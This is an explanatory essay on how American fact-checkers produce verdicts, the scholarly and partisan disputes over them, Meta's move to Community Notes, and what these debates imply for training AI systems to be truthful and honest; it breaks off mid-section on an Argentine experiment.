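# Partisan Disputes over Fact-Checking and Whether AI Truthfulness Can Rest on Agreed Facts

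## How fact-checks are made and why disputes over them matter for AI honesty

A fact-check is a published judgement by a journalist or organisation on whether a specific public claim is accurate. Most fact-checks of American politics end with a rating such as False or Half True. The trade is fairly young. FactCheck.org started in 2003 with the backing of the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, and PolitiFact, then a project of a Florida newspaper, and The Washington Post's Fact Checker column followed in 2007, according to *The methodologies of fact-checking* by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. Fact-checking has since become a partisan issue. Republicans trust fact-checkers much less than Democrats do, and in 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, stopped paying for fact-checks in the United States.

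Disputes over fact-checking now reach beyond journalism, because companies that want their AI systems to tell the truth have to decide what counts as true in order to train them. Some people infer from these disputes that there is no neutral ground truth for judging an AI system's honesty. Ground truth means the answer treated as correct when people or AI systems are scored. How far that inference holds depends partly on what a fact-check consists of.

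### From a claim to a verdict

Fact-checkers begin with claim selection, the choice of which statements to check. PolitiFact's journalists look for statements in transcripts, press releases, campaign brochures, television and social media. According to *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, they then ask whether each statement rests on a verifiable fact, seems misleading or sounds wrong, is significant rather than a slip of the tongue, is likely to be repeated, and would make a typical person wonder whether it is true. The Washington Post's *About The Fact Checker* reported that about half of the paper's fact-checks in 2018 began with a reader's inquiry. Lucas Graves, a researcher who sat in on a training session at FactCheck.org, reported that its writers typically pursue only false claims and often drop a claim that proves true.

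The fact-checkers don't claim that this yields a representative sample. According to Ballotpedia, PolitiFact's founder Bill Adair told journalism students in 2011, "We're not social scientists." PolitiFact tries to choose statements from both parties "without keeping count", and more often checks whichever party holds power. The Post also checked the party in power more often, and its editors warned readers that the column might look one-sided when one party controlled the White House and Congress.

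Next the reporter contacts the speaker and asks for the evidence behind the claim. Then comes independent research: earlier fact-checks, databases, government reports, academic studies, interviews with experts. PolitiFact and FactCheck.org publish a list of sources with each article. Their methods differ in ways that could matter to the result. PolitiFact leans on outside experts more than FactCheck.org does, while Glenn Kessler, who wrote the Post's column from 2011, told Graves that he preferred not to consult them at all and trusted his own decades of reporting. (Kessler took a buyout in July 2025, unsure whether the paper would replace him, as TheWrap reported in *Washington Post Fact Checker Exits*.)

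At PolitiFact, the reporter proposes a rating and settles it with an assigning editor, who takes the draft to two more editors. The group asks whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker proved it, and how PolitiFact has handled similar statements before. The three editors then vote, and two votes decide the rating. Graves watched 25 of these meetings. Most took 10 to 15 minutes and ended unanimously, though some ran for hours, and one panel could not decide until someone replaced an indecisive member.

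In this procedure, the burden of proof lies with the speaker. In 2012, for example, Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that someone had told him that Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president, had paid no taxes for ten years. Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, pointed out at the time that somebody probably had told Reid that, and that no outsider could know whether the charge was true until evidence appeared. PolitiFact still gave Reid its harshest rating. The verdict makes most sense as a judgement that Reid had made a grave accusation with nothing to support it, not as a finding that Romney had paid his taxes.

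### The rating scales

PolitiFact's scale, the Truth-O-Meter, has six steps. The Post's column rates claims in Pinocchios, named after the puppet whose nose grows when he lies. Its guide matches one, two and three Pinocchios to "mostly true", "half true" and "mostly false". The ratings in the last two rows match less closely.

| PolitiFact | The Washington Post |
|---|---|
| True: accurate, with nothing significant missing | Geppetto Checkmark: wholly true, and usually a surprise |
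| Mostly True: accurate, but needs clarification | One Pinocchio: selective or exaggerated, with no outright falsehood |
| Half True: partly accurate, but lacks important details or context | Two Pinocchios: significant omissions or exaggerations, perhaps some error |
| Mostly False: some truth, but ignores critical facts | Three Pinocchios: significant error, or technically correct but very misleading |
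| False: not accurate | Four Pinocchios: "whoppers" |
| Pants on Fire: not accurate, and ridiculous | No separate step |

The number of Pinocchios reflects accuracy and, to some extent, blame. The Post judged a prepared text more harshly than an off-the-cuff remark, and could add Pinocchios when a politician repeated a claim after it was debunked. It could also mark a verdict as pending when the evidence was too complicated to settle, whereas PolitiFact's six-step scale has no rating for unresolved claims.

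Fact-checkers disagree about whether to grade claims at all. FactCheck.org has never used a scale, and its former director Brooks Jackson called such ratings "by their nature subjective". He gave the example of a senator's claim that a majority of Americans are conservative. In the poll that PolitiFact cited, 40 percent of Americans called themselves conservative, 35 percent moderate and 21 percent liberal. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly True and later changed that to Half True. Jackson would have called it false, though he added that conservatives are still the largest of the three groups. He and PolitiFact accepted the same poll numbers but disagreed about the label. Kessler told the Columbia Journalism Review that the Pinocchio was "a marketing gimmick" and that he and his colleagues could spend hours debating whether a claim deserved three or four.

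### What the fact-checkers' own code requires

Fact-checkers have a common code of principles, launched on 15 September 2016 by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which is based at the Poynter Institute, a nonprofit that trains journalists. Poynter (2016) counted 35 organisations from 27 countries among the first signatories. Poynter also owns PolitiFact, one of the best-known fact-checkers, so the network that certifies fact-checkers shares a parent with one of them. Independent assessors judge each application against 31 criteria, and an advisory board reviews their work.

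In *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, the International Fact-Checking Network groups its criteria under five commitments, which cover non-partisanship, sources, funding, method and corrections. A state, party or politician may not control a signatory's editorial work. Signatories must apply the same standard of evidence to equivalent claims regardless of who made them, must not "unduly concentrate" on one side, and must explain publicly how they select claims. They must give sources in enough detail for a reader to repeat the work, check each key element against more than one named source where more than one exists, and present the evidence for and against each claim. They must also disclose every funder that provides 5 percent or more of their revenue, and openly correct mistakes when someone brings credible evidence of them.

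These commitments govern conduct, so an organisation can satisfy the code and still reach a wrong verdict, which is presumably why the code also requires a corrections policy. The code doesn't prescribe a rating scale either. FactCheck.org, which doesn't use one, signed in 2016 alongside PolitiFact and the Post, which do.

### Meta's programme and its end

In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, began to pay outside organisations to check posts on its platforms. Fact-checkers had to sign the International Fact-Checking Network's code to qualify, though signing did not guarantee a place, according to the network's *Commit to transparency*. The fact-checkers rated posts that looked false or misleading, and Meta decided what to do about them. It could make a post less visible, attach context, or notify people who had shared it, according to a statement by LatamChequea, a network of 47 Latin American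 fact-checking organisations, published in la diaria as *LatamChequea pide a Meta que no reemplace la verificación independiente*.

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the programme would end in the United States. He complained that the fact-checkers were politically biased, and the company argued that their work had fed censorship. Meta replaced them with Community Notes, a system copied from X in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta said it expected the notes to be "less biased" than the fact-checkers. Testing began on 18 March 2025. Clubic's *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* reports that Meta ended the American fact-checking programme about three weeks after it launched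 the notes.

On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America, from Mexico to Argentina. It left out Brazil, its largest market in the region, which holds a presidential election in October, as La Nación noted in *Meta comienza a probar el reemplazo de la verificación de datos*. During the test the public cannot see the notes, and fact-checking continues. Meta hopes the notes will eventually make the fact-checking programme unnecessary but has given no date, the Buenos Aires Times (2026) reported. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its content decisions, has urged it to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

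Fact-checkers answer the charge of censorship by saying that they never removed anything. PolitiFact says that it determines accuracy and the platforms then decide "what, if any, action to take". Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights group, made the same point to the Oversight Board in *Comentarios a Consejo Asesor de Contenido de Meta sobre notas comunitarias* (2025), writing that fact-checkers neither deleted posts nor penalised accounts. The platforms did make those decisions, but Meta could cut a post's reach because a fact-checker had rated it, so a user who lost readers that way had some reason to blame the rating as well as the company.

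Fact-checkers' answer to the charge of bias is weaker, or at least harder for outsiders to check. They point to the code, their published sources, and years of work that Meta itself used to praise. They also argue that the notes depend on them. In a March 2026 opinion quoted by la diaria, the Oversight Board found that fact-checkers are among the sources note writers cite most. Volunteers also do not pick the same claims as fact-checkers. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found a corrective note on only 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Meta replied that notes now label twice as many posts a day as the old programme did. These points do not settle whether the old verdicts were fair to both parties.

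### Honesty and truthfulness in an AI system

Meta could step back from judging claims by handing the job to its users. "We don't think we should be the arbiters of truth", the company writes in *Community Notes*. A chatbot's maker can't hand off that job as easily, because the chatbot answers every user in its own words.

An AI system is honest if it asserts only what it takes to be true, and truthful if it asserts only what is true. Suppose a model was trained only on texts written before 2020, and someone asks it which country has the most people. If it answers "China", it is being honest, but the answer is wrong because India has since overtaken China. If it answers "India" to please an Indian user while still taking China to be the most populous, it is being dishonest, even though the answer is true.

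Testing an AI system for truthfulness requires an answer key, called the ground truth, while testing it for honesty requires finding out what the system takes to be true and comparing that with what it asserts. Developers often train a reward model to score another model's answers, then use the scores to guide that model's further training. If the scores are to favour true answers, someone also has to supply examples of true and false ones. That is easy for a question like the population of India. Published fact-check verdicts are an obvious source of examples for claims like a senator's remark about taxes, but using them extends the dispute over fact-checkers to the AI system.

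### The argument in steps

The inference from distrusted fact-checkers to contested AI honesty runs as follows:

1. Democrats and Republicans dispute the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, and they do so along party lines.
2. So the ground truth is contested: there is no set of answers that both sides accept as correct.
3. Training an AI system to be truthful requires such a set of answers, so a developer who does it takes a side.
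4. So honesty is no less contested a target for AI training than values are.

If the argument holds, asking for an honest AI is as political as asking for a just one. People who will never agree about abortion or taxation might still agree that a machine should not tell them falsehoods, but a developer could not make it honest without taking sides between them.

Surveys and survey experiments give the most direct evidence on whether fact-checkers' verdicts divide people by party. Some can also detect expressive responding, in which people give answers that show loyalty to their side instead of what they believe. Counts of how often each party's politicians are rated False are also relevant, as are verdicts that fact-checkers withdrew, because critics cite both.

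Whether disputes over verdicts show that the ground truth is contested depends on what people are disputing. Someone can reject a fact-check because they think it gets the facts wrong, or because they object to the organisation, its choice of claims or the wording of the label, as Jackson did with the conservative "majority". Philosophical argument helps to separate these reasons. Agreement studies measure how often fact-checkers agree with one another and with lay panels, which are groups of ordinary people, balanced by party, whose ratings are averaged. Data on what people share online and the record of Community Notes offer evidence from outside the laboratory. Claims that are literally accurate but mislead their audience are a separate hard case.

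Whether a developer must take a side depends on how many factual claims are disputed, which researchers can estimate by classifying large numbers of claims. It also depends on how training a model on facts affects its politics, which tests of language models address. The last step in the argument moves from truthfulness, which requires a set of correct answers, to honesty, which concerns the system's own beliefs. That step draws on the definitions above and on experiments that try to measure truthfulness and honesty separately.

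## What people disagree about when they dispute a fact-check

Brooks Jackson and PolitiFact read the same poll and disagreed about whether conservatives were "a majority". Since 2013 a few scholars have argued over how much of fact-checking resembles that case. Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler, political scientists at the University of Miami, started the argument by attacking the whole practice. Michelle Amazeen, who taught advertising at Rider University, answered them in 2015, and Uscinski replied later that year.

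### The charge of naivety

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected that fact-checkers rate statements that have no plain answer. One objection was to giving several claims a single rating. If a politician makes five claims and a fact-checker rates them together as Half True, readers may think that each is half true, when perhaps three are true and two are false. Uscinski and Butler also objected to ratings of predictions, which can't yet be judged accurate or inaccurate, and of causal claims. To check whether a tax cut created jobs, for instance, a fact-checker has to know what would have happened without it. They also pointed out that a falsehood is a lie only if the speaker means to deceive, which fact-checkers can rarely show.

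"The Epistemology of Fact Checking" argues from fact-checkers' habits that they tacitly assume "there cannot be genuine political debate about facts, because facts are unambiguous", and so see a lie whenever a politician contradicts them.

The argument has two premises, that fact-checkers often rate claims that have no plain answer and that they do so because they think facts are never ambiguous. Researchers can test the first premise by counting. In *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, Nieminen and Sankari (2021) examined 846 articles from a random sample of PolitiFact's work from 2007 to 2019, after excluding a dozen on whether politicians had changed position. PolitiFact had given a single rating to several claims in 279 of the articles (33 percent) and had rated something the researchers considered uncheckable in 92 (11 percent).

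Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator, made one of the bundled claims. She said that millions of Americans need mental health care, that Iowa has only 64 public psychiatric beds, and that other states are in a similar position. PolitiFact rated the whole statement Mostly True. Nieminen and Sankari thought the first part was true but the comparison between states looked doubtful, since Iowa had two beds per 100,000 people and the country had 11.7. Mitt Romney's prediction that Pakistan would soon have more nuclear warheads than Britain was one of the uncheckable claims. PolitiFact also rated it Mostly True, because experts found it plausible.

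So Uscinski and Butler were right that these habits exist, and bundling at least is common. But by Nieminen and Sankari's count, at least 475 of the 846 articles, or 56 percent, had neither fault. The true share may be smaller, because they left causal claims out of their criteria and did not check whether any rating was correct. They also had to use judgement to decide what was uncheckable, and they did not always agree when both separately coded the same fifth of the sample.

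The second premise is much weaker. A journalist can rate a prediction without believing that facts are unambiguous, for example because readers want a rating and the scale has no option for "nobody knows yet". Before they vote, PolitiFact's editors ask whether a statement can be read another way, which suggests they think facts sometimes need interpreting. Lucas Graves, who watched those meetings, argued in *Anatomy of a fact check* (2017) that fact-checkers have their own practical theory of knowledge. He wrote that when institutions are unsettled, fact-checkers look more at whether the available facts fit together than at whether a claim matches the facts directly.

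The complaint that fact-checkers accuse speakers of lying doesn't fit PolitiFact well either. Nieminen and Sankari found no article in their sample that did so, and PolitiFact's definition of its Pants on Fire rating doesn't mention intention. Still, the name comes from a children's rhyme about liars, so readers could understandably take the rating as an accusation of lying.

### Amazeen's reply and Uscinski's rejoinder

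Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, accused Uscinski and Butler of the fault they criticised in fact-checkers, because they picked examples from outlets that included some with no regular fact-checking practice and then generalised to the whole trade. Her criticism of their method has merit, but the later count shows that bundling is also common at PolitiFact, which does little besides fact-checking.

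On claim selection, she answered that fact-checkers aim to inform people about particular public claims, not to establish who lies most. This is a good defence of a single verdict but not of averages. An average over claims that journalists chose for their news value can mislead even if every rating in it is right. According to Ballotpedia's *Academic studies of political fact-checking*, Uscinski and Butler had complained specifically that The Washington Post displayed a politician's average rating.

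Her main evidence was that any two of the three big American fact-checkers agreed at least 95 percent of the time on claims they had both examined in campaign advertisements from 2008 and 2012. She inferred that they were probably right, because they had reached the same conclusions from different vantage points. She added that fact-checking has a role as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception.

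Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, attacked the inference in two ways. The bar for agreement, he thought, was too low. Amazeen had counted every degree of inaccuracy as the same result, so that one Pinocchio and Pants on Fire would have counted as a match. She told Poynter (2017) that she did this because the scales of PolitiFact and the Post do not line up step by step. Hardly any of the claims in her study had received a "true" rating, though, and in that situation fact-checkers will agree almost whatever their reasoning. Suppose that two fact-checkers each fault 95 of 100 advertisements and choose the five to clear by lottery. They will still agree on about 90 of them. (Amazeen did report a figure that corrects for chance, which she said passed the required minimum.)

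His other objection was that shared political bias could explain the agreement as easily as shared access to the truth. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because fact-checkers consult one another's earlier work and so are not fully independent. But bias explains the agreement less well than he claimed. A shared bias against Republicans would explain why fact-checkers agree in faulting Republican advertisements, but not why they would agree in faulting Democratic ones. Lay panels offer a better check, since their members do not share one political bias.

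Uscinski also said that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about causes. By drawing this distinction, he accepts that some political claims are verifiable, and Ballotpedia reports that he acknowledged fact-checking could benefit society if journalists kept to such claims and used consistent methods. Amazeen defended fact-checking mainly as a response to unambiguous deception. Their views on plain, verifiable claims are therefore fairly close. They disagree mostly about how often fact-checkers go beyond such claims and whether anyone should trust them when they do.

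Later work has mostly tried to improve fact-checking. Suomalainen, Nykanen and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-checking in journalism*, took the criticism seriously and concluded that greater rigour, better presentation and engagement with audiences could strengthen the practice, provided fact-checkers admit the subjective parts of their work. Nieminen and Sankari suggested a separate category for claims that nobody can rate.

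### Five things a dispute can be about

The scholars were arguing about several things at once, as are most people who reject a fact-check. They may dispute the fact itself, how much evidence is enough, what the claim means, which claims the fact-checker chose, or who has the right to judge. Asking what would change the objector's mind is a simple way to tell these disputes apart.

In an invented case, a mayor says, "Violent crime has fallen by a fifth since I took office." Police recorded 1,000 violent crimes in the year before she took office and 800 last year. The local newspaper rates her claim True, and five readers object.

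| Subject of the dispute | What the reader says | What would change the reader's mind |
|---|---|---|
| The fact | "The police miscounted. There were 980 last year." | A recount |
| The evidence | "Police records miss every crime that victims don't report." | An agreed standard of evidence, or more evidence, such as a survey of victims |
| The meaning | "Threats are violent crimes too, and you left them out." | An agreed definition |
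| The selection | "Fine, but you never checked what she said about the budget." | A different sample of claims |
| The judge | "Who made this newspaper the referee?" | The same verdict from someone the reader trusts |

New data might persuade either of the first two readers, so asking for their own estimates also helps tell them apart. The reader who thinks the police miscounted has a different number, while the reader who distrusts police records may have none and may even think the mayor is probably right. The dispute over Harry Reid's claim about Romney's taxes was of this second kind.

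People who disagree about what a claim means may agree about everything that happened. If the newspaper had written that violent crime fell by a fifth excluding threats and by a tenth including them, the reader who wanted to include threats would have had nothing to dispute. Donald Trump's claim that he had been tougher on Russia than Barack Obama is harder to fix this way, because toughness has no agreed measure. Nieminen and Sankari classed it as uncheckable, though one of their reviewers thought it was borderline.

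A reader who objects to claim selection can accept every verdict a fact-checker has published. In 2011, the political scientist Eric Ostermeier assumed for the sake of argument that PolitiFact rated statements fairly, and still asked whether its choice of statements explained why Republicans did worse. Selection is an editorial decision with real effects. *The truth game* (Cazzamatta, 2025) uses interviews with 40 fact-checkers and an analysis of 3,154 debunking articles from eight countries to examine what makes inaccurate information worth checking. A collection of articles about inaccurate information can't show how often politicians tell the truth.

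Objections to the fact-checker are the hardest to interpret. Some people object on principle, as Uscinski did when he wrote that fact-checking may be "a veiled continuation of politics by means of journalism". Others distrust the fact-checker because they think it got earlier stories wrong, and we then have to ask what they dispute about those stories. Fact-checkers give verdicts but say that people are free to disagree, as an interviewer at Poynter put it to Graves in 2016.

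The test relies on honest answers, and people often have more than one objection. If a reader rejects the recount, then the survey of victims, then every definition and judge, their objection is probably not to the crime figures. They may instead be answering out of loyalty to a party, so surveys of partisan disagreement need some way to detect this expressive responding.

These differences matter for an AI system too. A chatbot can state which definition and records it is using instead of reducing the mayor's claim to a one-word rating. Its users choose most of the questions, which partly answers the complaint about selection, although the developer still chooses the training questions. The objection to the judge remains because a company decides which answers to reward.

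### From "people disagree" to "there is no fact"

In arguments about AI honesty, a "contested" ground truth can mean either that people dispute the answers, as they do for many claims, or that no correct answer exists. If no correct answer exists, a developer who picks one is only expressing a preference. Training a model to give a correct answer may anger many people, but whether the answer is correct doesn't depend on what the developer prefers.

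The argument that there is no fact because people disagree relies on a false premise, something like "if there were a fact, people would agree about it". When two friends add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, they do not conclude that the bill has no total, and at least one of them has made a mistake.

Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, come close to this premise. If claims were "unambiguously false", they write, "no one would believe them because their falseness would be universally apparent". But people can believe a claim that has a clear meaning and decisive evidence against it if they have never seen that evidence. The authors mostly argue, more modestly, that truth is hard to find and that experts often get it wrong, which makes sense only if there is something to get right. They advise researchers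 to describe beliefs as, for example, "disputed by fact-checkers" instead of calling them false. This is sensible advice for opinion researchers, who can often work without deciding who is correct. But a chatbot that described every disputed claim as merely disputed would mislead users about the claims that the evidence has settled.

The more modest inference is that if people disagree about a question, nobody knows the answer yet. Disagreement supports this only to the extent that people disagree more often about open questions than about settled ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that partisans split on 80 percent of open questions and 60 percent of settled ones. Someone who first thought a question equally likely to be open or settled should raise the probability that it is open to only 57 percent after seeing a partisan split. If experts split on 80 percent of open questions and 10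 percent of settled ones, a split among experts should raise that probability to 89 percent.

Amazeen treated agreement among fact-checkers as evidence of accuracy, but Uscinski objected that they might agree for other reasons. Similarly, Democrats and Republicans might disagree even when there is a true answer, because of loyalty, different news sources or different definitions.

Disagreement is good evidence that a question is unsettled when the people involved have seen the same evidence, mean the same thing by the claim, have formed their views independently and have nothing to gain from either answer. Economists who have read the same studies and still disagree about how a tax cut affected employment come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Supporters of different parties who disagree in a poll about last year's crime figures usually don't, because many of them have never looked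 at the figures.

Some claims have no correct answer, but disagreement does not show which ones. PolitiFact once considered what kind of electoral defeat counts as a "shellacking". The word has no fixed threshold, and it would have none even if everyone agreed about a particular election. Nieminen and Sankari's example of a value claim is that Rembrandt's paintings are better than Picasso's, which a fact-checker could not verify even if everyone agreed with it.

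## Surveys and survey experiments on distrust and on factual disagreement

Researchers who write about distrust of fact-checkers usually cite a survey that the Pew Research Center ran in February and March 2019. In that survey, 70 percent of Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side, compared with 29 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of independents, as Walker and Gottfried (2019) reported in *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor one side*.

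Americans were more likely to see bias in news organisations than in fact-checkers. In the same survey, 72 percent of adults said that news organisations favoured one side, including 89 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats. So Republican suspicion of fact-checkers is partly suspicion of journalists. But Democrats' views of fact-checkers and news organisations differed more than Republicans' did, so the partisan gap was wider for fact-checkers (41 points) than for news organisations (32 points).

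### What questions about trust measure

Pew asked respondents whether fact-checkers tend to deal fairly with all sides or tend to favour one. Someone who objects only to which claims get checked could still choose "favour one side". The question measures perceived fairness, so it doesn't show how many Republicans think the verdicts are wrong. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) blur this distinction in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, where they write that according to surveys 70 percent of Republicans believe fact-checkers are biased "and that their corrections cannot be trusted". The 70 percent matches Pew's figure, but Pew asked only about bias.

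Republicans question whether the news media rely on facts as well as whether they are fair. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults in July and August 2026, included a question about how often various sources rely on factual information. Forty-five percent of Republicans said media reporting rarely or never does, compared with 18 percent of Democrats. Partisans were harshest about each other's campaign messages. Seventy-three percent of Democrats said Republican messages rarely or never rely on facts, and 66 percent of Republicans said the same of Democratic ones.

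Trust in a source can also change fast. In 2024, 72 percent of Democrats and 26 percent of Republicans had at least moderate trust in what federal agencies told them about the government. By 2026, with Donald Trump back in the White House, the figures were 41 percent for Democrats and 49 percent for Republicans. Because the parties moved in opposite directions, people are probably judging who runs the agencies more than how accurate their figures are, though some of the change may be a sensible response to what the agencies now publish. YouGov (2026), which polled 2,102 adults in May, also found that Democrats' net trust in CBS (the share who trust it minus the share who don't) fell by 32 points in a year.

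Partisan distrust of fact-checkers varies between countries. Carson and colleagues (2023) found high trust in fact-checking in a survey experiment with 8,235 Australians, which used a false story about how former prime minister Scott Morrison had treated flood victims. In *Doubt the Messenger*, Aruguete, Calvo and Ventura (2022) reported that government and opposition supporters in Argentina placed the newspaper *La Nación* at very different points on a scale from progressive to conservative. They differed much less about Chequeado, the country's leading fact-checker, and put it close to the centre.

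### Warning labels and people who distrust them

Carson and colleagues also found that about a third of their participants trusted the fact-check but were still likely to engage with the false story. Cameron Martel and David Rand of MIT studied whether people in the United States who distrust fact-checkers still act on their verdicts.

*Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) describes a survey of 1,000 people that tested an eight-question measure of trust in fact-checkers. One question asked how often professional fact-checkers can be trusted to check the news fairly. People on the right trusted fact-checkers less, and the partisan gap was wider among people with more knowledge of the news, stronger analytical thinking and better web skills. So Republicans don't distrust fact-checkers simply because they know little about the news. Well-informed Republicans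 may have more specific complaints, or they may just know better what their party's leaders say about fact-checkers.

Martel and Rand then ran 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Each participant saw between 12 and 36 headlines, some true and some false. A control group saw no labels, while the treatment group saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false headlines. In ten of the experiments people judged whether the headlines were accurate, and in the other eleven they said how likely they were to share them. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, reported these reductions:

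| Effect of a warning label on false headlines | All participants | Participants who most distrusted fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 27.6 percent lower | 12.9 percent lower |
| Sharing | 24.7 percent lower | 16.7 percent lower |

These are relative reductions. If 40 of every 100 people would believe a false headline without a label, the label would bring that down to about 29 on average and to about 35 among the most distrustful. The effect on belief was therefore roughly half as large among the most distrustful as it was on average.

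Martel and Rand suggested several reasons why warning labels might influence people who say they distrust fact-checkers. Some people may trust fact-checkers' skill but distrust how they choose headlines to check. For others, the stated distrust may have been expressive responding. A label may also prompt people to look harder at a headline and notice that it is implausible, or they may accept that one headline is false while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general. People may also worry that sharing something with a warning will hurt their reputation, though this explains the drop in sharing better than the drop in belief. The experiments don't show how much each reason contributes, but most of the reasons imply that the person ends up accepting the verdict.

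The experiments put labels only on false headlines, so they show that people defer to labels but not that people can tell accurate labels from mistaken ones. Mistaken labels might have had the same effect.

Several other studies have varied who issues the warning. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) reports that in an experiment with 216 people, warnings lowered belief in misinformation even when they came from openly partisan fact-checkers. The sample was small, and *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the wider evidence on sources as mixed. It cites an experiment by Yaqub and colleagues (2020) in which fact-checkers' labels deterred people from sharing false stories more than labels from the news media, the public or AI did. *Journalistic interventions matter*, based on a survey of 1,003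 American adults, found that people thought labels from professional fact-checkers were more effective than labels from algorithms or other users.

An AI system that took over fact-checking wouldn't start with more public trust. In AP-NORC's poll, 9 percent of adults said they would be extremely or very likely to consider information factual if an AI bot had verified it, compared with 17 percent for the media and 49 percent for scientists.

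### Agreeing that a headline is false but not on removing it

In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) tried to remove disagreement about facts from the dispute over content moderation. In the summer of 2021 they showed each of 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two headlines from a set of 18, taken from claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated false. Nine favoured each party. One pro-Republican headline claimed that Joe Biden had broken his own mask mandate hours after signing it, and a pro-Democratic one claimed that 85 percent of Americans had approved of his first speech to Congress. They told every participant that fact-checkers had established that the headline was false, then asked what should happen to it.

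| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The social media company should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| I would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |
| It is accurate (pro-Democratic headlines) | 25% | 21% |
| It is accurate (pro-Republican headlines) | 11% | 32% |

The last two rows show that telling people a headline was false did not convince all of them, so Appel and colleagues looked separately at people who agreed that it was inaccurate. Republicans in this group were still half as likely as Democrats to want the headline removed, and more than twice as likely to call removal censorship. The gap also persisted on the eight headlines that both parties rated similarly inaccurate. Appel and colleagues acknowledged that Democrats and Republicans who recognize a headline as false may differ in ways the survey didn't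 measure, but their analyses all found a partisan gap in the same direction.

About 34 percent of Republicans wanted a false headline removed whichever party it favoured, so they weren't protecting their own side's falsehoods. Democrats were more lenient towards headlines that favoured their own party. 75 percent wanted pro-Republican headlines removed, but only 64 percent wanted pro-Democratic ones removed. A mediation analysis attributed a little over 60 percent of this leniency to Democrats being more likely to believe headlines that favoured their party. Beliefs about accuracy explained very little of the much larger difference between Democrats and Republicans in support for removal.

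A dispute over removal is about what should happen after a verdict, so it doesn't fit any of the five kinds in the example of the mayor's crime figures. Such disputes may also help explain distrust of fact-checkers. Before Meta ended its American fact-checking programme, it could cut a post's reach, and someone who objected to that on principle had a reason to resent the fact-checkers even when they were right.

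Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, found a similar division. They asked 2,564 people whether to remove posts that denied election results, the Holocaust or climate change, or that opposed vaccines. Most respondents preferred stopping harmful misinformation to protecting free speech, but the parties differed on all four topics. Appel and colleagues pointed in particular to the 30 percent partisan difference on the Holocaust posts, because beliefs about accuracy alone can't explain a difference that large.

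These preferences may not be permanent. Appel and colleagues cited a study about fifteen years old in which Democrats cared more than Republicans about protecting free speech. If the parties have since switched positions, the current split may partly reflect what party leaders have been saying, and not only deep differences in values.

### Whether an explanation earns more trust than a label

Drolsbach and colleagues examined trust in particular verdicts. They showed 1,810 Americans, balanced by party, 36 social media posts, half of them misleading. A control group saw only the posts. A second group saw a flag on each misleading post saying that expert fact-checkers had found it misleading, and a third saw a similar flag crediting community fact-checkers. The last group saw a real note from X's Community Notes explaining what was misleading about each misleading post. Everyone who saw a fact-check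 rated how trustworthy it was on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1.

The notes scored 0.63, the expert flags 0.59 and the community flags 0.57. Crediting ordinary users instead of experts therefore did not raise trust by itself, and may have lowered it slightly. This is some evidence against the idea that people reject fact-checks mainly because professionals write them. Drolsbach and colleagues concluded that the notes' explanations made the difference. In AP-NORC's poll, 71 percent of adults said it was extremely or very important that information they consider factual explains how someone gathered it, although people may overstate how much they care about this.

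No group in the experiment saw an explanation written by professional fact-checkers. X users with diverse viewpoints had already approved the notes, so the notes may have been unusually good. The results therefore don't show whether an article from FactCheck.org, which gives no ratings, would have done at least as well.

Explanations didn't close the gap between the parties. Biden supporters' trust in the notes averaged 0.68, and Trump supporters' averaged 0.58. Across all types of fact-check, the averages were 0.64 and 0.56. Replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust by 4.8 percentage points overall, but by only 2.3 points among Trump supporters when the post suited their side.

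Even so, Trump supporters rated most of the fact-checks as at least somewhat trustworthy, which is hard to reconcile with Pew's 70 percent if we take that figure as a measure of disbelief. The samples differ, since Drolsbach and colleagues recruited theirs through an online panel, and so do the questions. Someone can think that fact-checkers as a group are unfair and still find a particular correction reasonable. The expert flags also raised ratings of how misleading a post was, by 5.5 points among Trump supporters and 8.5 points among Biden supporters.

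### Whether publishing verdicts makes a fact-checker look biased

Fact-checkers might lose credibility simply by issuing verdicts, since every verdict disappoints somebody. This is difficult to test because a researcher who shows one group a "True" verdict and another a "False" verdict on the same claim must usually lie to one of them. Aruguete and colleagues avoided this problem by using a tweet that the Argentine news site Infobae had published twice, saying that Argentina had just recorded its highest daily number of COVID-19 cases. The claim was false in October 2020 and true in May 2021, so the fact-checker Chequeado could honestly give it either verdict, depending on the date.

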